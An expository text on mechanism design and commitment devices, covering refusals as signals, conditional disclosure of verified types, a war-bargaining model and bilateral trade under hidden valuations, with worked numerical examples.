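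When a player refuses, the other players also learn something about that player. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, show that some outcomes are achievable only with a contract that certain types turn down.

Their example has two firms that sell the same good at a price of 1 minus their total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 0.7. Firm 2's is 0.65 or 1 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. A third party offers them a cartel contract. If either firm refuses, they compete by choosing outputs simultaneously, each in its own interest. If firm 1 believes that its rival has the low cost with probability β, its expected profit from competing is

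π_1(β) = ((0.6 − 0.35β) / (4 − β))².

At β = 0.5 this is 14,745 millionths. All profits below are also in millionths. If firm 1 will learn its rival's cost before they compete, its expected profit is the average of π_1(0) = 22,500 and π_1(1) = 6,944, which is slightly less, at 14,722.

The information hurts firm 1 because firm 2 knows that firm 1 has it. If firm 2 has a low cost and firm 1 knows this, firm 2 expects firm 1 to cut back, so it raises its own output from 0.114 to 0.133. Firm 1 loses more from this response than it gains from knowing its rival's cost.

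The third party can exploit this with a contract that only a low-cost firm 2 will sign. Firm 1 produces nothing, and firm 2 produces its monopoly output of 0.175 and pays 6,944 to firm 1. A low-cost firm 2 keeps 23,681, more than the 10,000 it would get after refusing. A high-cost firm 2 would lose money under the contract, so it refuses. Firm 1 then knows that its rival has high costs and produces its own monopoly output. The lower-cost firm serves the whole market in both cases, and firm 1 expects 14,722. Firm 1 can't do better by refusing, because firm 2's decision would reveal its cost anyway.

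The outcome is achievable only if the high-cost type refuses the contract. If one contract covered both cases and every type of firm 2 signed it, firm 1 would learn nothing from firm 2's signature. Firm 1 could then refuse, compete under its original beliefs, and expect 14,745.

Partial revelation hurts firm 1 even more. Suppose a high-cost firm 2 signs a quarter of the time and a low-cost one always signs. Firm 2 then refuses with probability 3/8, and firm 1 learns from a refusal that its rival has high costs. A signature raises β to 0.8. Firm 1 therefore expects (3/8) × 22,500 + (5/8) × 10,000, or about 14,688.

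No contract can reduce firm 1's expected profit further. Whatever firm 2's decision reveals, firm 1's possible beliefs must average to the original 0.5, so its expected profit is an average of points on the curve π_1. The lowest such average lies on the largest convex function that never exceeds π_1. Celik and Peters prove that this construction gives a lower bound on every type's payoff in any game of this kind with independent types. If π_1 equals that convex function at the original belief, as it does here for β of 0.8 or more, refusals achieve nothing that a contract everyone signs couldn't.

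The effect in this example is tiny, since 14,688 is only 0.4% below 14,745. The example matters more because it shows that a designer who considers only contracts that everyone will sign can wrongly conclude that an outcome cannot be achieved.

### Signalling without a refusal

In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters have players reveal information through their contracts instead. Each player submits a list of mechanisms and a public statement about its own type. If the players submit the same list, their statements determine which mechanism on it is used. Otherwise the contracts are void and each player acts in its own interest. Players can therefore make refusing less attractive to each other without anyone having to refuse.

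This makes truth-telling harder, because players report their types after hearing the statements. In the paper's example, both firms have hidden costs. Firm 2's statement lowers firm 1's expected payoff from refusing, from about 188 to 186 if firm 1's cost is 48 and from about 94.4 to 94 if it is 56. An agreement that pays firm 1 exactly these lower amounts passes the ordinary IC condition. But once a statement has revealed that firm 2's cost is high, a firm 1 with cost 48 can claim a cost of 56 and earn 190. The firms can fix this with transfers that depend on both the statements and the reports, but other games don't always allow such a fix.

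Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, avoid the problem by withholding information unless somebody refuses. Before the players decide whether to sign, each reports its type to a signalling device. If anyone refuses, the device publishes a partly scrambled version of the reports, and the players compete with that knowledge. A party to a lawsuit could do this by telling its attorney to release certain facts only if settlement talks fail.

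In the cartel example, firm 2 would report its cost to a device that moves firm 1's belief to 0 or 0.8 if firm 1 refuses. Firm 1 then expects 14,688 from refusing, just as it would if high-cost rivals sometimes turned the contract down. Balzer and Schneider prove more generally that any outcome achievable with refusals can also be achieved with a contract that everybody signs, provided that the contract can reproduce the outcomes of competition and prescribe different outcomes for different reports. Because the device reveals nothing when everyone signs, it gives players no new reason to lie inside the agreement.

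The threat works only if the player that refuses can't commit to ignoring the news, and if the device does what its owner promised. Balzer and Schneider describe an incumbent that knows which of two technologies customers want, and a rival deciding which one to copy. Competition is fiercer when the rival's technology is closer to the incumbent's. Revealing the right technology would intensify competition and reduce the rival's profit to zero, so it is an effective threat. Once the rival has refused, however, the incumbent would rather keep the rival uncertain. If the incumbent can choose its signal at that point, the threat fails completely.

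The cartel example has a milder version of this problem. A low-cost firm 2 earns more if firm 1 is certain that firm 2's cost is low than if firm 1 puts the probability at 0.8. If firm 2 could choose its signal after a refusal and back it with evidence, it would prove that its cost is low. Firm 1 would then expect 14,722 instead of 14,688.

### Threats that a player would not want to carry out

The signalling in Celik and Peters's example would be unnecessary if firm 2 could bind itself to a punishment. It could then threaten to flood the market and hold firm 1's profit to zero, as they note of the contracts in Myerson's model. The lowest expected profit that firm 1 will accept therefore depends heavily on what happens after it refuses.

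| What follows firm 1's refusal | Lowest profit firm 1 accepts |
|---|---|
| Firm 2's device floods the market | 0 |
| The firms compete, and firm 1 has learned nothing | 14,745 |
| They compete after firm 1 has learned firm 2's cost | 14,722 |
| They compete after the most damaging partial signal | 14,688 |

The top row corresponds to Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player gain by departing from its plan while the others keep to theirs. If nobody refuses in equilibrium, a player never has to carry out its threat to punish refusal, so it can threaten something that would hurt itself. The other rows correspond to perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires each player to act in its own interest after a refusal, given beliefs that follow from what it has seen.

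Forges's theorem uses Nash-style threats and admits every outcome that is feasible, IC and INTIR. Requiring the other players to act in their own interest after player i refuses can only remove outcomes from this set, because any equilibrium they play is itself a punishment policy, usually milder than the harshest one available.

Sometimes the stricter standard rules out every agreement. Forges and Horst change their example so that the investor gets 4 for matching the expert's bet and 0 otherwise. In the proposed contract, the expert reveals the state and bets on it, and the investor tosses a coin. The expert gets 2.5 and the investor 2. If the expert can threaten to toss a coin after a refusal, the investor can't expect more than 2 by refusing, so it signs. But an expert that is free to choose will still bet on the true state. The investor has learned the state by then, so it refuses, matches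 the expert's bet, and gets 4. No other contract meets the stricter standard either.

In the coordination game, by contrast, requiring the response to a refusal to be credible does not rule out the efficient policy. Suppose player 1 of type n refuses and both players then act in their own interest. Type g of player 2 always plays d, so player 2 plays c with some probability x no higher than p. Player 1 can then get the larger of 3x and 1 − x, which is at most the larger of 3p and 1. The efficient policy gives it 1 + p, which is at least as large as both 3p and 1 whenever p is at most 1/2. So wherever the policy passes the IC test, type n does at least as well by accepting it as by refusing.

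"Credible" is a fairly weak standard, because perfect Bayesian equilibrium hardly restricts what players believe after an unexpected refusal. In the cartel example, if firm 2 unexpectedly refuses, firm 1 may conclude that firm 2 has high costs. A low-cost firm 2 then expects only 10,000 from refusing, instead of the 13,061 it would expect if firm 1 kept its original beliefs. Celik and Peters mention a stricter alternative called ratifiability, under which players may attribute a refusal only to types that would not lose by refusing.

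Commitment devices don't need credible threats if they bind, because the owner has no choice when it is time to punish. The practical question is whether a player's commitment stays in force when the other side doesn't sign. An ordinary contract is void in that case, so its parties can count only on responses they would choose anyway.

### Who can leave, when, and knowing what?

Anyone judging a real agreement should first find out who can leave. A cancellation clause may let only one party leave, and then only that party's payoffs have to meet the stricter condition. Leaving may also require a fee. In the coordination game at p = 0.3, a fee of about 0.18 for leaving after the reports would make lying and then leaving no better than reporting honestly, and the efficient policy would still be achievable.

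For p between 1/5 and 1/2, the efficient policy works if the devices fix the actions before anybody reads the reports, but fails if players can withdraw after reading them. A designer can make the agreement work by keeping the reports sealed until the actions are fixed, without changing the prescribed actions or making the punishments harsher.

What a player would know if it left also matters. It may have seen the other side's accounts or inferred something from the other side's willingness to sign, or it may be about to read what the other side's lawyer releases. This knowledge can make leaving more attractive, as in the coordination game, or less attractive, as for firm 1 in the cartel. The designer has to work out how the remaining players would respond to a player that left with this knowledge, and whether anything still binds them to respond more harshly.

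## Adding verified disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

When a target policy fails the truth-telling check, the players can settle for a less efficient policy, as in the repaired coordination game, or they can make lying impossible. To do that they need verifiable disclosure, meaning a player can show its type but can't fake it, as when a firm opens its books to an auditor. The firm may still prefer to keep them closed, especially if the other side could use the contents against it.

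DiGiovanni and Clifton address this reluctance by making disclosure conditional. A player's device reveals the player's type only to players whose devices meet a stated condition, so the player knows what the others have committed to do before they learn that type.

### A device with two functions

In this model, each player's device contains a response function and a disclosure function. The response function picks the owner's action, as before. The disclosure function takes the other players' devices and returns a 1 for each player who will learn the owner's exact type and a 0 for each who will learn nothing new. No device can send a false type.

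Both functions depend on the other players' devices themselves, as in Kalai and colleagues' model, so two players can each condition disclosure on the other's commitment to disclose without circularity.

In Forges's setting, each device contains a reported type, so different types submit different devices. Here, every type of a player can submit the same device, which acts on its owner's true type. A deviator that reads the device learns the agreement but not its owner's type.

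### The theorem and its proof

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of such a game are exactly those that are feasible and INTIR. This is Forges's characterisation without the IC condition.

To sustain a target policy μ, the players agree on μ and on a punishment policy against each player. Each then submits a device with two rules:

- Disclose the owner's type to every player that submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
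- If everyone submitted the agreed device, play the owner's part of μ(t). Otherwise, play its part of the punishment.

Suppose there are three players. If all three submit the agreed device, they all learn the true types t, so their devices have the information needed to carry out μ(t).

Now suppose player 3 submits a different device. Players 1 and 2 still recognise each other's devices, so they tell each other their types but tell player 3 nothing. They can then use a punishment that depends on both their types. Player 3 has to act on its prior beliefs about those types, which is the situation INTIR describes, so its expected payoff is no higher than under the target. Any different device triggers the punishment, even one that would have disclosed and acted exactly as agreed, because the others check only which device it is.

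The converse holds for the same reason as it did for Forges's devices. A player can always decline to commit, so no equilibrium can give that player less than INTIR requires.

With Forges's devices, the IC condition served only to deter a player of type t_i from falsely reporting s_i, which led to μ(s_i, t_−i). With verified types, no device leads to μ(s_i, t_−i) when the true type is t_i. The agreed device discloses the player's true type, so a player that withholds its type has submitted a different device, and the others punish it. Withholding therefore counts as refusing, which INTIR already covers.

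### The coordination game at p = 0.7

In the two-type coordination game, the original target policy failed at p = 0.7 because type n could gain by posing as type g. The table gives the expected payoff of each option.

| | Takes part honestly | Poses as the other type | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type n, types only reported | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Type n, types verified | 1.7 | Impossible | 0.75 |
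| Type g, types only reported | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Type g, types verified | 3 | Impossible | 3 |

With verification, type n's best option is to take part, so the original policy is sustainable again. The same holds for every p, since the policy always satisfies INTIR. At p = 0.7, type n would take part even if its device could read the random signal and predict the punishment, because refusing would then give it only 1.5.

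The gain over the repaired policy is small. Type n gets 1.7 instead of 1.63, and a short calculation shows that the difference is at most about 0.07 for every p. Verification matters much more if players can withdraw after learning each other's types. In that case, no policy survives above p = 1/5 without verification, but the original policy survives at every p once types are verified, because it gives each type at least its minmax payoff against every partner.

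Conditional disclosure can also achieve outcomes that public contracts can't. In Peters and Szentes's example with a target payoff of 3 for each player, an uninformed player could deviate, read the informed player's type from that player's contract, and get at least 3.17. If the informed player's device discloses only to a matching device, the deviator must act without knowing the type, and the harshest punishment limits its payoff to 1.5.

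### Is every efficient outcome sustainable?

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe their result more broadly, writing that "any efficient payoff can be attained in equilibrium" and that efficiency "is always attainable".

The first statement is too strong, because the theorem covers efficient payoffs only if they are also INTIR. Suppose the players of the coordination game agree that both will play c unless both are of type g, in which case each plays its favourite action. This policy is ex post efficient, because in every row player 1 gets 3 and no other choice of actions would help player 2 without hurting player 1. But type g of player 2 expects only 3 − 2p, or 1.6 at p = 0.7, and it can get 3 by refusing the agreement and playing d. The policy therefore fails INTIR, and by DiGiovanni and Clifton's converse no device can sustain it.

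The second statement is true if it means that the players can always sustain some efficient policy. Any Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the base game satisfies INTIR, as Forges and Salomon note. In a finite game, we can modify such an equilibrium by replacing its actions, for each combination of types where it is inefficient, with an efficient choice that leaves nobody worse off. The new policy is ex post efficient, and every type's expected payoff is at least as high as before, so it still satisfies INTIR. It may well violate IC, so this argument doesn't work without verification.

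### Why players often disclose without conditions

Players who can prove their types may not need conditional disclosure, because silence can also reveal information. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's lifetime costs. If the customer sees no such chart for another model, they can draw conclusions from its absence.

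Suppose a furnace will save its buyer $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000, all equally likely. Only the seller knows the figure, but the seller can prove it, and buyers pay whatever they expect to save. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay $2,500. Sellers of the two best furnaces would then do better by proving their figures. Only sellers of the two worst would still be silent, so buyers would pay them $1,500, and the seller of the $2,000 furnace would disclose too. Buyers would then know that any silent seller has the worst furnace. Economists call this process unravelling.

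The coordination game unravels in a similar way. Suppose the devices treat any player that proves nothing as type n. Type g then gets 3 if it proves its type and only 1.7 (at p = 0.7) if it doesn't, so it discloses. Type n can't prove that it is type g and has no reason to prove anything else. The original policy therefore works with plain disclosure. It requires less verification than the general theorem assumes, since only type g has to be provable.

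Unravelling stops early if buyers aren't sure that the seller has proof. Suppose half of all sellers have none, regardless of how much their furnaces save. A silent seller may then be unable to disclose, so buyers pay it about $2,167, and a seller that can prove a saving of $2,000 prefers to stay silent. Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. If proof costs $600, a seller whose furnace saves $2,000 would keep $1,400 after disclosing, which is less than the $1,500 it gets by staying silent.

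Disclosure can also fail when it is free and everyone is known to have proof. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and fuller version of their paper, discusses an auction in which two firms both pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses, each bids half the square of its valuation, and their payoffs total 1/3 on average. If they bid nothing and a coin toss determines the winner, the average total is 1/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can win with a token bid, and the average total is almost 2/3. That policy isn't incentive compatible, because without verification the firm with the lower valuation would overstate it.

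A general result by Hagenbach and colleagues, which DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, helps identify the safe cases. If we draw an arrow from each type to every type it would like to be mistaken for, and the arrows never form a cycle, full unravelling is guaranteed. In the furnace example, every arrow points from a worse furnace to a better one, so buyers can always assume the worst about a silent seller. But if two types would each like to be mistaken for the other, no single assumption about silence is bad for both.

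Players who can't make commitments may use information badly even when all of it is disclosed. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), AI agents traded in simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Telling agents the buyers' exact values and the sellers' exact costs, rather than only how these were ranked, led them to demand more, and many profitable trades failed. The share of possible gains realised fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 agents and from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7 agents. The effect varied by model and setting. In one-to-one bargaining, giving agents the exact figures, rather than telling them only whether a deal was possible, raised GPT-6 Sol's score for reaching balanced agreements from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. The experimenters imposed the disclosure, and the agents couldn't commit in advance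 to how they would use it.

### A war that inspections do not prevent

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a costly war. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar) uses a trade-off between risk and return to explain why countries may fight anyway. A country that doesn't know how strong its opponent is can make a small offer that a strong opponent will reject, or a generous one that it would regret making to a weak opponent.

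DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this model by giving one country a weak point. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1. If country 2 rejects the offer, they fight, and the winner takes the whole territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't. For illustration, suppose country 2 is strong with probability 0.2. It wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

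A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and war breaks out whenever country 2 is strong.

If a strong country 2 could prove its strength and nothing else, country 1 would offer it 0.6 and there would be no war. But country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will find out which. When country 2 is strong, a sneak attack on the right place raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.15, so country 1 won't attack if it has to guess.

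| | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2 stays silent, and they fight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It admits inspectors without conditions, accepts 0.6, and suffers a sneak attack | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| It discloses only to a country 1 that has committed to offer 0.7 and not to attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The strong country therefore prefers war to unconditional inspections. Country 1 also can't assume the worst about a silent opponent. If it attacks one place, assuming the weak point is there, an opponent whose weak point is in the other place gains by staying silent. Each of the two kinds of strong country 2 would like to be mistaken for the other, and this kind of cycle can prevent unravelling.

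*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2018) argues that both strong and weak states may hide their strength in real crises. An opponent that doesn't know how strong a country is may choose a poor military strategy, and the country can gain more from that mistake than it would gain diplomatically by revealing its strength.

### How conditional disclosure changes the outcome

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 2 discloses everything if and only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 gets 0.7, a weak one gets 0.3, and the two countries never fight. Without verification, the solution would fail because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

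Country 1 expects 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 from this agreement, which is less than the 0.68 it expects without any devices. It takes part only because country 2's device commits country 2 to fight, whether weak or strong, if country 1 refuses, which would leave country 1 with 0.52. A weak country 2 wouldn't want to carry out that threat if it could get slightly more than 0.2 by accepting an offer. The agreement is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on a binding threat.

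That threat is unnecessary if the payoffs change slightly. If the strong country gets 0.62 and the weak one 0.22, country 1 expects 0.70, and everyone does better than without devices. Country 1 then stays in the agreement even if refusing would lead only to ordinary play.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that efficiency in this example requires conditional disclosure, which is right for the numbers used here. Without verification, a peaceful agreement has to give country 2 the same share whether it is strong or weak, because otherwise a weak country 2 would imitate a strong one. A strong country 2 won't accept less than 0.5, even if country 1 threatens to accompany the war with a sneak attack on a randomly chosen place. That leaves country 1 with at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.52 it can get by fighting.

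But the claim is false for some priors. If country 2 is strong with probability 0.6, war still breaks out without devices. A flat share of 0.6 for country 2 now satisfies both IC and INTIR, since country 1 keeps 0.4 and would expect only 0.36 from a certain war. Commitments without disclosure can then prevent war, although this again requires the threat that a weak country 2 would fight.

Better inspections might also solve the problem. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, plain disclosure would be enough, because the agreement doesn't depend on where the weak point is. DiGiovanni and Clifton show more generally that when players can prove any true statement about their types, plain disclosure combined with commitment devices sustains exactly the feasible and INTIR policies that are incentive compatible with respect to the information that remains hidden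 after unravelling.

That condition fails in another example, where a village's warriors are camped on a mountain and their position determines how strong they are and where an enemy's paratroopers would like to land. The village can prove any true statement about the position, but it stays silent if its strength is below about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, because uninformed paratroopers will land higher up the mountain, farther from the village. The two sides then fight, even in some cases where both would have preferred a settlement.

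### The promise not to use the information later

The war example works only if country 1 keeps its promise not to attack. The model guarantees this because the sneak attack is an action in the base game, and country 1's device fixes all of its actions there. But country 1 still knows where the weak point is after the game ends. The theorem assumes that the commitment covers every later use of the information that could hurt the player who disclosed it.

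Suppose country 1 will break the promise with probability r. A strong country 2 that discloses then has an expected loss of 0.2r. If the agreement gives it 0.62 of the territory, it does better by staying silent once r exceeds 10%. A share of 0.7 would make disclosure worthwhile up to r = 50%, but country 1 would then have to concede more territory to make up for its own unreliability.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that this problem affects any cooperation that requires sharing private information, since parties can't credibly promise not to exploit what they learn. They propose letting agents commit to forgetting it. People can't do this, but software running in secure hardware might be able to. Forgetting would suit the war example well, because country 1 needs to know country 2's strength only until the offer is fixed and never needs to remember the weak point.

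### What must hold in practice, and what it costs to lose it

The players must be able to prove their types. If they can't, the IC condition applies again, and type n's payoff in the coordination game drops from 1.7 to 1.63 at p = 0.7. The loss is far greater in the war example, where no peaceful agreement is possible without proof. Unreliable proof is also a problem, because an honest player that can't produce it can't be distinguished from one that refuses to. Suppose player 1 is of type g but can't prove it, so it stays out and plays c. If player 2 is of type n, its device plays the punishing lottery and matches c only a quarter of the time, which gives player 2 an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of 1. A designer can avoid this harm by specifying a separate response to missing proof, but players with proof may then pretend they have none.

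A deviator must not learn what the other side discloses. In the guessing game, a deviator that could read the punisher's type could double its payoff. In the war example, country 1 would learn where the weak point is without being bound to anything. A software agent's source code could also reveal its type, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for its strategy separate from its private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something that a device has refused to disclose. With three or more players, the punishers also need a private channel to share their types. Without one, they can use only punishments that don't require knowing each other's types, and these may be milder unless values are private and independent.

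The devices must also recognise each other. Suppose both countries want peace but submit devices that don't match, and each device punishes the other country as a deviator. The countries then fight regardless of country 2's strength, and war wastes 0.2. Without devices they fight only when country 2 is strong, so the average waste is 0.04. Devices with this punishment therefore reduce the average waste only if they match more than 80% of the time. If country 2 gets 0.62 or 0.22 under the agreement, the devices can instead return the countries to ordinary play after a mismatch, which leaves them no worse off than without devices.

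DiGiovanni and Clifton expect matching to be hard for AI systems whose commitments are implicit in the parameters of a neural network. Independently trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Developers may also disagree about which of several efficient outcomes is fair, and devices with different targets won't match even if each can read the other perfectly. DiGiovanni and Clifton's computer programs relax the need for identical devices, but they allow a deviator to gain by a small margin.

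## Worked example of bargaining over hidden valuations

A buyer and a seller bargain over one item. The item is worth either 10 or 2 to the buyer, and supplying it costs the seller either 0 or 8. The buyer's two values are equally likely, as are the seller's two costs, and the value and cost are independent. Each player knows only its own figure. The values and costs are those from Myerson's sale, divided by ten.

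In the base game, each player names a price or refuses to trade. If both name the same price p, the buyer gets its value minus p and the seller gets p minus its cost. Otherwise both get 0.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 |

Trade is worthwhile in three of the four cases. If the players traded in exactly those three, their joint gain would average (10 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3.5.

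Either player can hold the other to a payoff of 0, whatever the other's type, by refusing to trade. Neither can be pushed lower, because either can refuse. Refusal is therefore a uniform punishment, and INTIR requires only that every type expect at least 0. The punishment involves no lottery, so a deviator can't gain by predicting it. It is also credible, because a player that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

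### Splitting the difference invites lying

Myerson's midpoint plan sets a price of 5 if the gain is 10, 9 if the buyer's value is 10 and the seller's cost is 8, and 1 if they are 2 and 0. As noted earlier, it tempts a low-cost seller to claim a high cost. A buyer worth 10 (meaning one that values the item at 10) has the same incentive to claim a low value:

| | Seller's cost is 0 | Seller's cost is 8 | Average |
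|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 3 |
| Claims to be worth 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | No trade, 0 | 4.5 |

If both lied, they would never trade, even when the gain was 10. In the equilibrium described earlier, only the seller lies, and the average gain falls from 3.5 to 3.

### Why no prices work

Other prices might remove the incentive to lie. Let the price be p when the gain is 10, a when the buyer's value is 2 and the seller's cost is 0, and b when the buyer's value is 10 and the seller's cost is 8. A buyer with value 2 takes part only if a is at most 2, and a seller with cost 8 takes part only if b is at least 8.

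A buyer who values the good at 10 is honest if (10 − p) + (10 − b) ≥ 10 − a, which requires p to be at most 10 + a − b. A seller with cost 0 is honest if p + a ≥ b, which requires p to be at least b − a. Since b − a is at least 6, p would have to be both at most 4 and at least 6, so no price satisfies both conditions.

More elaborate payments, such as a fee that a player owes even without a trade, don't help either. Suppose a buyer with value 10 claims to have value 2. It pays and trades as a buyer with value 2 would, but gains 8 more from each trade. Under the efficient policy, a buyer that reports 2 trades half the time, so a buyer with value 10 will lie unless it expects at least 4 from honesty. Economists call this payoff an information rent. A seller with cost 0 also needs a rent of at least 4. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the rents average at least 2 + 2 = 4 in total,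 but trade produces only 3.5 on average.

An outsider could make up the missing 0.5. The small-gain trades would happen at prices of 2 and 8. When the gain is 10, the buyer would pay 4, the seller would receive 6, and the outsider would add the difference of 2. The gain is 10 in a quarter of meetings, so the outsider would pay 0.5 per meeting on average.

The result depends on the players' possible valuations and their probabilities. If the buyer's low value were 2.5 and the seller's high cost 7.5, prices of 5, 2.5 and 7.5 would make efficient trade sustainable. With the original values and costs, let h be the probability that the buyer's value is 10, and also the probability that the seller's cost is 0. Efficient trade produces an average surplus of 10h² + 4h(1 − h) and requires average rents of 16h², so it is sustainable only if h is at most 0.4. As in the coordination game, lying becomes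 more tempting when the other player is more likely to be able to concede.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) contains the best-known result on this problem. In its model, a risk-neutral buyer and seller have independent private valuations of a single item. Each valuation has a continuous, positive probability density over its own interval, and the interiors of the two intervals overlap. The theorem states that, without an outside subsidy, no mechanism can simultaneously be incentive compatible, interim individually rational, and ex post efficient.

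The theorem doesn't cover the trade example, because a valuation with only two possible values has no density. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a two-value example in which efficient trade is possible. The seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely. The players trade at a price of 2 if both are willing. This is efficient, and neither player has a reason to lie. A buyer who values the good at 0 never trades, so a buyer who values it at 3 gains nothing by pretending to value it at 0. But in the trade example, a buyer who values the good at 2 sometimes trades at a low price, so a buyer who values it at 10 wants to pretend to value it at 2. We therefore had to calculate the rents directly.

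For valuations with densities, the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

∫ (1 − F_2(t)) F_1(t) dt,

where F_1(t) is the probability that the seller's valuation is at most t, F_2(t) is the same for the buyer, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible valuation to the seller's highest. If both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, which is as much as efficient trade would produce.

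The formula also shows that adding rare types can greatly raise the subsidy needed for full efficiency. Suppose that in the trade example the buyer could have any value from 2 to 10 and the seller any cost from 0 to 8, but intermediate values and costs were very rare. The required subsidy would rise from 0.5 to about 1.5. Full efficiency would also require trades involving these rare types, which would give a buyer with a value of 10 more types to imitate. But forgoing some of those trades would lose almost no expected surplus, so the best sustainable policy would hardly change.

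### The best sustainable policy

Since full efficiency is impossible, some worthwhile trades have to fail. We call a buyer with value 10 and a seller with cost 0 eager, and the other two types reluctant. Two eager players should always trade, because their trade produces most of the surplus that pays for the rents. Two reluctant players should never trade. In the two remaining cases, the gain from trade is 2. Let x be the probability of trade when only the seller is eager, and y the probability when only the buyer is.

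A buyer that claims to be reluctant now trades with probability x/2, so an eager buyer needs a rent of only 8 × x/2 = 4x. An eager seller needs 4y. The rents average 2x + 2y, and the surplus averages 2.5 + (x + y)/2. The surplus covers the rents if

2.5 + (x + y)/2 ≥ 2(x + y), or equivalently x + y ≤ 5/3.

At the limit, the surplus is 2.5 + 5/6 = 10/3, or about 3.33. If we treat the players alike, each small-gain trade happens with probability 5/6. Prices of 5, 2 and 8 then give these expected payoffs:

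| | Honest | Claims the other type | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager buyer or seller | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Reluctant buyer or seller | 0 | −4 | 0 |

No type gains by lying or refusing, so commitment devices can sustain the policy. Each device needs to contain only a report and a whole number from 1 to 6, so each player has 12 recognised devices, along with the neutral ones. When only one player reports being eager, the devices add the two numbers and cancel the trade if the sum is divisible by 6. As in the earlier construction, neither device may read the other's number before responding.

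The players must be unable to reopen talks after a cancelled trade, because the risk of losing a good trade keeps eager players honest. If only one of them is eager, both would still like to trade after a cancellation, since there is a gain of 2 to share. But if cancelled trades always went ahead later at the same prices, an eager buyer would get 4 by claiming to be reluctant and only 3.5 by being honest.

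Letting players withdraw after hearing the reports does no harm here, although it ruined the efficient policy in the coordination game. Honest players never trade at a loss, so they never want to leave. An eager player that poses as reluctant never makes a loss either. A reluctant player that poses as eager and then leaves gets 0, the same as if it had been honest.

The policy achieves 95% of the full gains of 3.5. This share can be much lower for other distributions of valuations. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best sustainable policy achieves at least half of the full gains when valuations are independent, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed.

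According to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026), deterring lies by destroying some money instead of cancelling good trades can't make the traders better off when valuations are independent and honesty only has to be best on average over the other player's types.

### A safer version for players that may know more

The probability of 5/6 deters lying only if the players don't know each other's types. Suppose an eager buyer finds out that the seller is eager too. The buyer gets 5 by being honest, but 5/6 × 8, or about 6.67, by claiming to be reluctant. If the small-gain trades happen with probability 5/8 instead, lying gets the buyer only 5/8 × 8 = 5. Then neither player gains by lying, whatever they know about the other and whatever the prior probabilities are, but the average surplus falls to 3.125.

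This safer version uses the fact that each player has only two possible types. Babaioff and colleagues note that if a mechanism must work for every possible valuation and pass the buyer's whole payment to the seller, honesty can be a player's best choice whatever the other player reports only under a posted price, possibly one drawn at random. In the trade example, a fixed price of 2 produces an average surplus of 3, because the item is sold whenever the seller is eager. A fixed price of 5 produces only 2.5. The players can trade at a fixed price without commitment devices, so the devices raise the average surplus by at most about 0.33 over the best fixed price.

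### Proving valuations

If the players can prove their valuations, conditional disclosure restores the full 3.5, because efficient trade at midpoint prices satisfies INTIR and lying is impossible. Each device reveals its owner's valuation only to a device that has committed to the midpoint rule. Eager types expect a payoff of 3 and reluctant types 0.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite setting as a reason for wanting verification, because efficiency and incentive compatibility can conflict there.

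Compared with the best policy without proof, eager types lose about 0.33 and reluctant types gain 0.5. Other prices would make both types better off than under that policy. At prices of 5, 1.8 and 8.2, eager types expect 3.4 and reluctant types expect 0.1.

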